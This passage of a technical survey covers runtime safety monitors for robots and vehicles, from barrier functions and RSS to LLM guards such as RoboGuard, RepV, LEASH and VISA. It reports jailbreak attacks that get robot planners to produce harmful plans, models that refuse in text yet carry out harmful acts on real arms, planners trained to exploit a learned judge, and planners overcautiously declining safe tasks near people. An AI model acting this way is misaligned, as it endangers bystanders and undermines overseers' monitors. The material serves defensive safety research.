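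A wrong assumption about the brakes can be much worse. The calculation above assumes the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose the engineer raises $\alpha$ to 3 to save time. The filter now allows 1.5 metres per second at 1 metre from the wall, but if the brakes slow the robot at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.125 metres to stop and hits the wall. The command on such a robot is an acceleration, and Ravaioli and colleagues describe higher-order barrier functions for this case, which limit the speed as well as the distance.

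Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues list other practical problems in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). With limited brakes or conflicting constraints, there may be no command that satisfies the filter. Finding a valid $h$ for a complicated machine with limited motors is an open problem. Near the boundary, small fluctuations in the measured state can switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

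### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for moving obstacles, such as a car ahead that may brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns the legal duty of care into formulas that a program can check, whatever kind of planner the car uses.

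For two cars in one lane, the safe following distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right),$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case the rear car accelerates at $a$ during that time and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as $b_f$.

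Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 3 metres per second squared, $b_r$ is 4 and $b_f$ is 8. During the response time the rear car covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, and the front car needs 25. The safe distance is therefore about 43 metres.

The required gap depends heavily on the braking figures. If the rear car can count on braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs only 14 metres. If a wet road cuts its braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 62 metres, and a car that still keeps 43 metres could hit the one in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say regulators should help choose these numbers. They also wanted to avoid a car so defensive that it blocks traffic, and a cautious choice leaves gaps that other drivers will fill.

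They prefer such a rule to road testing, which would take around 30 billion miles to show a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They also distinguish this problem from the one that safety integrity levels address, because a car whose hardware and software work as designed can still crash if its program makes a bad decision.

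RSS claims that a car following its rules will not cause an accident, and that no accidents would happen if every car followed them. A car that follows the rules can still be hit, for example when it is boxed in on all sides and a neighbour swerves into it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved part of RSS's claim with a theorem prover, showing that the rules prevent collisions in the lengthwise direction. The proof also covers code generated from the formal model, which the researchers ran in simulation to measure how closely the simulated cars matched the model.

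### Reachability checks

A reachability check calculates every state the machine could reach within a set time, allowing for uncertainty, and the monitor intervenes if any of those states is dangerous. For example, a robot whose position is known to within 5 centimetres and whose speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second will be 1.75 to 2.25 metres past its estimated starting position after two seconds. The plan fails the check if there is an obstacle anywhere in that range, even if the robot's most likely position is clear.

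For machines that turn and slip, the reachable set has a complicated curved shape, so the computer encloses it in a simpler one. The enclosure includes some states the machine can't reach, and this excess grows with every step, which makes the monitor block some safe commands. Tighter enclosures take longer to compute. Jäger and colleagues note that designers usually run the more precise methods in advance, because a check that misses its deadline gives no protection.

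### What the guarantees assume

Each guarantee applies to a real machine only under the following conditions:

| Method | Dynamics model | State estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | It predicts the next state correctly, and the backup performs as it did in the verification. | It is correct at every sample, and samples arrive often enough. |
| Black-box Simplex | It predicts the whole escape plan correctly for every disturbance considered. | It is correct whenever the module checks a plan. |
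| Control barrier function | It gives the true rate of change of $h$, and the motors can deliver the filtered command. | It is exact and continuously available. |
| RSS | Both cars accelerate and brake within the assumed limits. | The gap and both speeds are correct. |
| Reachability | The machine's real behaviour stays within the modelled range. | The true state lies within the assumed starting range. |

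Engineers can widen a margin to absorb an error of known size. If the robot's distance reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, a margin of 0.6 metres on the reading keeps the actual distance at 0.5 metres or more. A wider margin does not help when the sensors miss an obstacle, and a monitor that shares the planner's perception software makes the same perception mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, using at least two independent systems to detect each object and testing them on recorded data.

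### A standard for unmanned aircraft

The standards organisation ASTM International has written rules for using such monitors in aviation. The first edition of its standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covers unmanned aircraft and guides manufacturers on how to show an aviation authority that a monitor keeps the flight acceptably safe. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), says that parts of it may also suit aircraft with a pilot on board. Its worked examples include a ground collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot.

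The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. The manufacturer has to develop the four parts around it to certification standards. The input manager checks incoming data for consistency, the safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, the recovery function is the backup, and the switch chooses between the backup and the complex function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom were in the group that revised the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the same level of assurance as the job they protect. If the software for a job would need the highest level, the monitor and the backup need it too.

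The manufacturer also has to identify the conditions in which the protection works. Every condition in which the complex function will operate, such as each speed or altitude, needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer has to develop it or forbid flight in that condition. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend starting with everything the designers want the complex function to do and cutting that back to what the protection covers.

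In return, the manufacturer can use software that would never pass conventional certification and update it later with less repeated work. But the standard does not supply a monitor for any particular aircraft, so the manufacturer still has to do the difficult work of choosing limits and proving that the backup works.

### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

The avionics company Collins Aerospace tried the approach on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how his team deliberately trained the network poorly. In one case they trained it only on morning images and then used it to steer at four in the afternoon.

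Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one used GPS velocity. The second found the line with conventional image processing, and its estimate could also correct the GPS position. The third used inertial sensors and took over when the other two were unavailable. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager predicted where the aircraft was heading and commanded it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

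The slow command was meant to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor compared the camera images with the training data to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal speed.

In the runs that Cofer presented, the monitor intervened before the badly trained network could break the safety limits. The presentation gives no failure rates, and the team chose the defects itself. It also raises the question of whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They could in this case because GPS and ordinary image processing were enough to detect whether the aircraft was about to leave the runway.

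Collins later used a similar design for aircraft collision avoidance. In the system described in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a neural network and a conventional backup each proposed an avoidance plan, and a monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and selected a plan. A separate formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network supports using a monitor. It found that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction but failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

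### Recent tests on robots

The planner and the monitor may share a computer, which the mathematics does not account for. Neural networks usually run on Linux with large software libraries, and their response times vary. Nesti and colleagues put the network and the safety functions in two isolated virtual machines on one chip, so the monitor can switch to the backup even when the network crashes or misses a deadline. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and a wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they calculated a recovery region from its equations of motion. The rover's hazards were too varied to write as equations, so they used a safe envelope of simple limits.

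Jäger and colleagues measured how much of the protection shown in a model remains on a real robot. Their wheeled robot, designed for city tasks such as parcel delivery, had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. They made the main controller fail by reversing its steering commands, and a Simplex monitor switched to one of two verified backup controllers. Certifying each backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop. At runtime, the monitor looked up whether the predicted state was inside the recovery region.

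The first tests were simulations that used the same equations as the proof. The monitor predicted one control cycle ahead, or 0.05 seconds, and in 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. In a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, the robot strayed by 1.8 to 3.3 metres with the same monitor. On the real robot, the worst deviation in each test was between 5.4 and 11.4 metres.

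Looking further ahead made the monitor intervene earlier, which restored the limit:

| Prediction on the real robot | Largest deviation | Violations of the 1-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 interventions |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 interventions |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 interventions |

The 0.75-second setting came from trial and error, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from testing as well as from the proof. Seventy interventions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 4% by the rule of three, assuming the interventions are independent. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the certified model, which could replace the tuning. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds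 at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

The researchers then replaced the sabotaged controller with a neural network trained on recordings of a person steering the robot. They set the prediction horizon to 0.6 seconds and ran the robot three times on an outdoor test track. Its largest deviation was 0.41 metres. Excluding activations at the start and end of the track, the backup activated about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. This was a much milder test than the reversed steering, since there were only three runs and the network was fairly competent.

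The monitor's recovery region describes the robot's sideways distance from the path, its heading and the curve of the path. None of these variables represents a pedestrian on the path, so the monitor would allow a command to drive straight into one.

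## The case for checking what a plan means

An engineer could try to close that gap by requiring the delivery robot to stay at least half a metre from people. This would stop the robot driving into pedestrians, but it would also stop it handing anyone a parcel. The engineer could then allow a closer approach during a delivery, unless the person nearby is a toddler who has wandered over or the parcel is too heavy for the person reaching for it. These exceptions depend on facts that a distance sensor cannot measure, such as who the person is and what they are trying to do.

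Advocates of semantic validation expect any fixed list of limits to miss some harmful actions, because whether an action is harmful depends on its context. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, give the example of the command "move forward", which may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A bounds check could keep the robot away from a mapped cliff, but it is harder to set such a limit for people, because the robot often has to approach them to do its job.

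The list of limits would also be very long. A household robot that handles 200 kinds of object with 20 actions near 10 kinds of people faces 40,000 combinations, and each may need a different limit. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier robot model, calls the commonsense constraints of working around people "innumerable".

Some harms involve no dangerous movement. A robot can block a fire exit while standing still, or secretly film a visitor while moving slowly and far from anybody. The right behaviour also changes with the job, because a robot that inspects building sites has to enter hazardous areas that an office robot should avoid.

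One objection is that judging what a plan means usually takes a trained model, which is the kind of component the monitor is meant to guard against. RoboGuard, a monitor from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this by limiting the trained model to writing rules, which an ordinary program then enforces.

### How RoboGuard writes its rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safety system for robots whose planner is a large language model (LLM). The planner outputs a list of steps, such as going to a room or inspecting an object. Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's possible actions and a few rules in plain English. The three rules in the main tests were to respect privacy, not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

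While the robot works, it builds a map of regions and the objects in them. A second language model is given the map and the rules but not the user's instructions, so a prompt that makes the planner produce a harmful plan cannot directly influence the second model.

The guard's model reasons about what each rule means on the current map, then writes it in **temporal logic**, a formal language for rules about order and time. `G` means "always", `F` means "eventually", `!` means "not" and `->` means "implies". "Never go to the lab" becomes `G(!goto(lab))`. To stop the robot blocking an exit, the model can write `G(goto(exit) -> F(!goto(exit)))`, which lets the robot visit the exit as long as it eventually leaves.

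### A worked example with two rooms

Take a map with an office and a lab, where the robot has seen a chemical spill in the lab. The user asks whether the windows are shut, and the planner proposes to go to the office and then the lab. RoboGuard handles the plan as follows:

1. The guard's model connects the spill with the rule about hazardous areas and writes `G(!goto(lab))`.
2. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states. This one has two states, "acceptable" and "rule broken". Going to the lab moves it from the first to the second, and nothing moves it back.
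3. The program feeds the plan into the automaton one step at a time. The automaton starts in "acceptable", stays there for the office and moves to "rule broken" for the lab.
4. The plan has ended in "rule broken", so the guard rejects it and returns the safety formula in its place. Whatever the robot does next has to avoid the lab.

If the planner had proposed only the office, the automaton would have ended in "acceptable" and the plan would have gone through unchanged.

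Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the guard's output satisfies the generated formula whatever the planner proposes. The proof works because every plan in this format translates into exactly one sequence of symbols, and the automaton returns a definite result for each sequence.

The theorem does not show that the formula is right. If the guard's model does not classify a spill as a hazard, it generates no rule about the lab, and the automaton accepts a plan that drives the robot into the spill. The same happens if the map puts the spill in the wrong room. The theorem still holds in both cases. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on the generated formula matching the designer's intent, and they trace the guard's failures in their tests to missing or unsuitable rules. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as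 a tool.

Even so, the split is useful in practice because the formulas and the reasons for them are short written statements. An engineer who finds the robot in the lab can read them to check whether a rule was missing.

### How well RoboGuard worked

The tests concentrated on deliberate misuse, because a manipulated planner proposes harmful plans much more reliably than one that makes honest mistakes. The researchers chose seven harmful behaviours:

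- setting off a bomb near people
- blocking an emergency exit
- finding a weapon
- knocking a shelf onto someone
- entering a dangerous area
- secretly watching a person
- driving into a person

The experiments used ten wordings of each request and tested all 70 versions in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor settings, which gave 210 evaluations for each type of attack. The maps came from real buildings and grounds, with regions and objects added or removed at random.

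| Attempt to get a harmful plan | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Automated attack prepared against the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack that could see the guard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| Attack that could also see the map and the guard's rules | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner's own training led it to refuse nearly all the plain requests, but the automated attack overcame that training almost every time. RoboGuard then stopped most of the resulting plans, even when the attacker knew its internal rules.

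Most of this protection depends on the guard's reasoning. In the office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the full system. That rose to 12.8% when the model wrote its formulas without reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its output was also made more random. The automaton was the same throughout, so the difference came from the quality of the rules.

On a real wheeled robot, the attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without the guard and in none with it. Zero failures in 35 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. In one run, the attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The guard let the robot explore because the map was still empty. Once the robot had found someone, the guard wrote a new rule that kept it away from that person, whereas a fixed list of limits could not have changed during the run.

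The designer can also change the rules without changing the program. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. For a construction robot, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas. Across both sets of tests, the guard let through one unsafe behaviour.

These results warrant caution for three reasons. RoboGuard allowed every safe task, but the tasks were easy, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, so this is weak evidence about false alarms in borderline cases. The planner and the guard also shared both a model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the robot's map. If GPT-4o fails to recognize a danger, or the map omits it, the planner and the guard will both miss it, so the model and the map are each a possible source of common-cause failure.

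The third reason is that RoboGuard did much worse on a later benchmark, RoboJailBench. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that AI models write for robots, reports that RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the same automated attack from 81% to 31% on this benchmark. Attacks that the benchmark classes as "conceptual deception" still succeeded 94% of the time. The benchmark used different requests and a different planner, so the 2.3% in the original tests may not carry over to other robots and hazards.

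### Validators and the specifications they need

RoboGuard's model writes new rules as the map changes, whereas a formal plan validator checks a plan against a specification supplied in advance. The specification usually describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action, and its effects, which become true afterwards. The validator starts from the initial state and goes through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. At the end it checks whether the plan has reached the goal.

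For the tea-carrying robot, the action "hand over" might require the robot to be holding the object and standing next to the recipient. The plan "pick up the mug, go to the sofa, hand the mug to the child" passes. Without "go to the sofa", it fails because the robot is still in the kitchen. If the engineer adds a precondition that the object must be cool or the recipient old enough to hold it safely, the original plan fails when the tea is hot and the child is two. The validator applied both specifications correctly, but the first didn't include the hazard.

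*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states this limit explicitly. Its guarantee does not cover anything the specification leaves out, mistakes in matching the specification to the real scene, or failures of perception and movement. In its standard tests, an "unsafe" plan is usually one with an unmet precondition, such as moving a block while another block is on top of it. Such a plan may fail without hurting anyone.

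Xu and colleagues run a validator while the planner is still reasoning, because language models sometimes find a good plan and then abandon it. In a lift-scheduling task, the largest model they tested failed on 32 of 100 problems, and in 27 of those its reasoning had already contained a valid plan. Their system, SafeInferCom, pauses the model at words such as "wait", has it write out the plan so far, and runs the validator. If the plan is valid, the process ends immediately; otherwise, the system tells the model which step failed and lets it continue.

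This raised the largest model's average success rate from 82.8% to 93.2% across five problem types. Retrying after a failed plan raised it to 98.4%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem from the same specifications. Language models are therefore more useful where no such planner is available. In a simulated household that had a validator but no ready-made planner, SafeInferCom raised a mid-sized model's success rate from 20% to 59%.

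Somebody still has to write the specification, and if a language model does it, the result can be well formed but wrong. Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test in which the now-old GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. A planner could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% matched the problem in the original text. A validator would have accepted plans that solved a mistranslated problem.

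Several systems try to reduce such errors. SELP generates several temporal-logic formulas for the same instruction and chooses among them by vote. AutoTAMP has a language model compare the planned path with the original instruction and correct the formula if they disagree. On a simulated task with strict geometric constraints, this check and automatic syntax correction together raised its success rate from 42.7% to 87.7%. LogicGuard reviews completed runs, adds rules against the mistakes it finds, and removes rules that trigger too often.

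Li, Luo and colleagues note that small, stable requirements, such as a zone the robot must never enter, are easier to specify. These resemble the hard limits in the previous two sections. The intent behind a new instruction is harder to specify, and semantic validation would be most valuable there.

### Learning to predict the formal check

RepV is a learned verifier for rules in plain English. It avoids writing a formula for each new rule by learning when a language model's judgment of a plan is likely to be right. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, began with 400 plans and 15 rules for which they had already written formulas. They trained it as follows:

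1. A language model reads a plan and a rule, decides whether the plan complies, and explains why.
2. A model checker, a program that tests the plan against the rule's formula, gives the correct answer.
3. A small neural network learns to place each plan and explanation as a point in a ten-dimensional space, so that cases where the language model was right form one group and cases where it was wrong form another.

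RepV has no formula or model checker for a new rule. It takes the language model's verdict and finds which group the new point is nearest to. It keeps the verdict if that is the "right" group and reverses it if that is the "wrong" group.

In one example, the language model classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". The point representing the plan was closer to the group of wrong verdicts, so RepV reversed the verdict and gave a 97.1% probability that the plan complied. The model checker later confirmed that the plan complied.

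The probability comes from a second set of 400 examples. RepV finds those at least as close to the centre of the group as the new point. If $n$ examples are that close and $m$ of them belong to the other group, the estimate is in effect

$$\hat p = 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

With 200 examples that close and 6 from the other group, the estimate is 97%. This estimate is reliable only if new plans resemble those examples, which may not be true after the robot moves to a new building or gets a new planner.

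Yang and colleagues used RepV to check 40 plans against five rules for each of four machines. RepV was right at least 95% of the time in simulated driving and for a wheeled robot given the same tasks, and 90% of the time for a legged robot and a drone. In 200 checks per machine, that means up to 10 errors for each of the first two and about 20 for each of the others.

Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" when the language model and the model checker agree about it, even if they agree that it breaks the rule. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a formula, and the formula may be crude. For example, their formula for "yield to pedestrians" forbids a movement command in the step after the robot sees a pedestrian, so a robot that stopped on a railway crossing because it saw someone would comply.

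Yang and colleagues also used RepV's verdicts to choose training examples for the planner, which made its plans 10 to 20% more likely to comply. That may weaken RepV as a monitor, because a planner can also learn to produce plans that the judge wrongly approves. Li, Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which training a robot against a learned judge raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points but made it handle the wrong object 10.9 points more often.

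### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that a model reads before it judges or chooses an action. The best-known example is the three laws introduced in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, presents a method for generating longer constitutions automatically. The method can adapt the rules to a particular place and amend them to bring a model's answers closer to human judgments. The researchers argue that semantic safety has become urgent because models that can hallucinate or be manipulated by users now control robots that can touch people.

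*Gemini Robotics* (2025) measured the effect with ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about the safety of scenes and actions in text and images. Some of the questions come from real injury reports. The score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgments. It measures whether a model recognises a danger when asked, not whether it avoids the danger while doing a job.

ASIMOV-2.0, released later in 2025, has three parts. One covers how likely and how severe an injury would be, another tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body, and the third uses video in which a risk develops. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every leading model tested broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine a robot's limits, physics and images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025.

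Google DeepMind introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. Parada says it tests planning models that direct a VLA. The model has to refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when it is unsure. Google's announcement gives no scores for it, and the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to a separate safety report. Hansen and Xu say that, on other tests, ER 2 followed safety instructions and noticed people nearby better than its predecessor and other leading models did. *ARC* argues that a good benchmark score does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

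A runtime monitor has to be separate from the planner, so a constitution that only the planner reads does not count as one. LEASH, a system from November 2026, gives a written safety policy to a separate model. That model reviews the task, then each proposed action, then each opening of the gripper or pouring movement just before it happens. Li, Luo and colleagues report results on 92 simulated tasks, with a person reviewing every run. With GPT-6 Astra as the planner, the share of runs that caused harm fell from 11.2% to zero. With the weaker GPT-6 Luna, it fell from 61.2% to 12.7%. All four planners also completed more tasks safely, so LEASH did not reduce harm just by blocking everything.

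*LEASH* (2026) reports that in tests with a person beside a real robot arm, every planner except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks without moving the arm, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined them in simulation. With LEASH, the arm moved in a few runs but never finished a task. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models too cautious around people. A low harm rate here would be weak evidence that the monitor works, because the robot hardly did anything.

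### Comparing actions with reasons and instructions

A monitor can also check a plan by comparing it with the text the planner produced or with the user's request. Suppose a driving model outputs the text "slowing for the cyclist" and then a trajectory that speeds up. The monitor can detect the contradiction without any rule about cyclists, so nobody has to list the hazards in advance.

Models sometimes refuse a harmful request in text but comply when they control a robot. Li, Luo and colleagues cite simulated tests in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot requests when they answered in text, 25% when they wrote a program for the robot, and 18 to 19% when they commanded the arm directly. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra said in advance that it would refuse all 15 hazardous instructions, but when it controlled a real arm, it refused none and completed the harmful act in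 four cases.

Many VLAs give no reasons for their movements, but a monitor can still check whether those movements respond to the instruction. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) kept the camera image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". A separate VLM identified the new target every time, but OpenVLA's first movement changed noticeably in only 6.8% of cases.

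That result is close to no response at all. Jin and colleagues counted a change only if it was larger than 95% of the changes caused by rewording an instruction without altering its meaning, so harmless rewording would pass the threshold 5% of the time. The problem varies between models. Octo, a smaller VLA, responded in 42.7% of cases.

Their monitor, VISA, first extracts the target and any forbidden actions from the instruction. If the instruction is blank, impossible or prohibits the action, VISA withholds the movement. Otherwise, it can check whether the gripper is heading for the right object by testing whether

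$$\cos(v,\, p_t - p_e) - \cos(v,\, p_w - p_e) > \delta,$$

where $v$ is the movement, $p_e$ is the gripper's position, $p_t$ is the intended object, $p_w$ is a competing object and $\delta$ is a margin. The cosine is 1 when the gripper moves straight towards an object and 0 when it moves at right angles to it. If the mug is straight ahead and a knife is directly to the left, a movement 37 degrees to the left scores 0.8 for the mug and 0.6 for the knife. With a margin of 0.1, it passes. A movement at 45 degrees scores the same for both, so VISA flags it as ambiguous.

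OpenVLA on its own carried on as if nothing had changed for 92.7% of invalid instructions. Adding VISA reduced this to 2.8% while allowing 94% of normal commands. Those invalid instructions followed fixed templates. On 300 invalid instructions with more varied wording, VISA stopped 78%, while simply asking a VLM whether to proceed stopped 87% and allowed more normal commands. But VISA stopped all 800 examples of prohibitions such as "do not pick up the bowl", compared with 36.5% for asking the VLM. Using both methods stopped all 300 of the varied instructions and allowed 92% of normal commands.

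A mismatch is a good reason to stop the robot, since something has gone wrong between the instruction and the movement. A match is much weaker evidence that the robot should continue, because what it was told to do, or announced it would do, may itself be harmful. For example, if a parent asks the robot to give hot tea to a two-year-old, a plan to do so passes the check.

The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the action. Jin and colleagues found information about the correct target inside OpenVLA but could not establish whether the part that generates movements used it. They warn against false confidence in their own monitor, because its direction test does not cover collisions, contact or whether a grasp will hold. Perception errors can also go undetected, because a robot that mistakes the toddler for an adult may still do what it said it would.

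## The case for checking the inputs and evidence behind a plan

Bounds checks and semantic checks both rely on a description of the world, and both will approve a dangerous plan if that description is wrong. If a robot's sensor reports that a wall is 3 metres away when it is 1 metre away, a correct braking rule will let the robot drive into it.

Advocates of input validation conclude that a monitor should check the planner's inputs before it checks the plan. They can add that the planner and the monitor often use the same sensors, so one false reading can mislead both. A test of a reading also works whatever the machine is about to do. An engineer can test for a frozen distance sensor without listing the accidents it might cause.

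### Testing one reading at a time

The simplest tool is a range test, which rejects values that the machine cannot produce, such as a car's speed of 900 kilometres per hour. A rate-of-change test compares each reading with the one before it. Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example of a position that may change by at most 5 metres in a second:

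$$|x(n) - x(n-1)| \le 5.$$

If three successive readings are 15, 100 and 20 metres, the test fails at 100 and again at 20. The 20 is probably correct, but the test can only show that two successive readings are incompatible, not which one is wrong.

Sensors and neural networks often produce brief, harmless errors, so engineers usually add rules about how long an error can last. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a monitor that NASA and Boeing researchers designed in 2022 for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. As in the Collins tests, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The heading error should stay between −10 and 10 degrees, but the monitor allows values outside that range for less than two seconds. Another rule can limit such lapses to three in 20 seconds. With the two-second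 allowance, an aircraft moving at the monitor's speed limit of 5 metres per second could roll 10 metres before an alarm.

### Comparing readings with each other and with physics

With two sensors, a monitor can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take the median, or middle value. If the sensors report 2.0, 2.1 and 50.6 degrees, the median is 2.1, while the average is 18.2. This method fails if two sensors go wrong in the same way, for instance because ice has blocked both.

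A monitor can also use a physical model to predict the next reading. It raises an alarm if the measured value $z$ is too far from the predicted value $\hat z$:

$$|z - \hat z| > k\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual size of the difference and $k$ is a number that the engineer chooses.

Comparing a sensor reading with a model's prediction catches some faults that simpler tests miss. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 0.5 metres per second while its distance sensor is stuck at 3 metres. The reading passes a range test because 3 metres is plausible, and a rate test because it never jumps. From the same reading, the model predicts 2.5 metres one second later. With $\sigma$ at 0.1 metres and $k$ at 3, the half-metre difference exceeds the 0.3-metre threshold and raises an alarm. But the same alarm would occur if the sensor were right and the robot's wheels were spinning on a wet floor,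 making the model's prediction wrong.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A camera can work perfectly and still produce an image that the neural network handles badly. To detect this, a monitor can reduce each image to a few numbers, such as brightness and contrast, and measure how far they are from those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

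where $x$ holds the numbers for the new image, $\mu$ holds their averages over the training images, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary, separately and together.

Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and an average contrast of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the two vary independently. An image taken at dusk, with a brightness of 60 and a contrast of 40, is three standard deviations from the average on brightness and one on contrast, so $D$ is $\sqrt{9+1}$, or about 3.2. If the threshold is 3, the monitor rejects the image. About 1% of ordinary images would also exceed that threshold if brightness and contrast are normally distributed. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly every ten seconds, which is another reason for rules about duration.

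The taxiing network shows why such a test is useful. It steered satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm, because its developers had trained it on bright images. Earlier in the morning the runway was too dark, and by 3 pm the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture.

Some unusual images are harmless. He and colleagues simulated dirt on the lens with a black square and mapped where it disrupted the steering. In much of the image it made no difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the system fail. Their monitor weighs each spot of dirt by its position, so harmless spots don't stop the aircraft. The map depends on how the network was trained, so developers would need to check it again after retraining.

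### False readings in an emergency braking system

Gautham and colleagues compared a monitor that checks the data with one that checks the controller. In their simulation, a car combines camera and radar data to estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead. The braking controller uses these estimates to choose between a warning, two stages of partial braking and full braking.

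The data monitor tested whether the relative speed changed by more than 1 metre per second between readings a tenth of a second apart. The functional monitor tested whether the controller braked as hard as its inputs required.

The researchers inserted false relative speeds at 3.1 and 4.4 seconds. The data monitor detected both, but the functional monitor missed them because the controller was responding correctly to the numbers it received. The researchers then introduced a fault that kept the controller in the first stage of braking when it should have moved to the second, and the car hit the obstacle. The functional monitor raised an alarm, but the data monitor did not, since the readings were accurate.

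The experiment is a clear but small demonstration. The data monitor detected a fault, but the controller recovered from the false readings without a crash, so there was no accident to prevent. The rule might also cause false alarms on a real road. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the most important object changes, and the relative speed can jump even though the reading is correct. A monitor that rejected that reading could delay the braking.

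### Qantas flight 72

Several aircraft accidents show that a safety function can cause harm when it acts on false data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. Three units supplied its flight computers with data such as airspeed and angle of attack.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains that one of the units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The unit was probably attaching one measurement's label to another's value. Many of the spikes put the angle of attack at 50.6 degrees when it was actually about 2, and the unit marked most of its false air data as valid.

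The flight computers did check the angle of attack:

1. They compared the values from all three units.
2. If the values agreed, they used the average of units 1 and 2.
3. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed significantly from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

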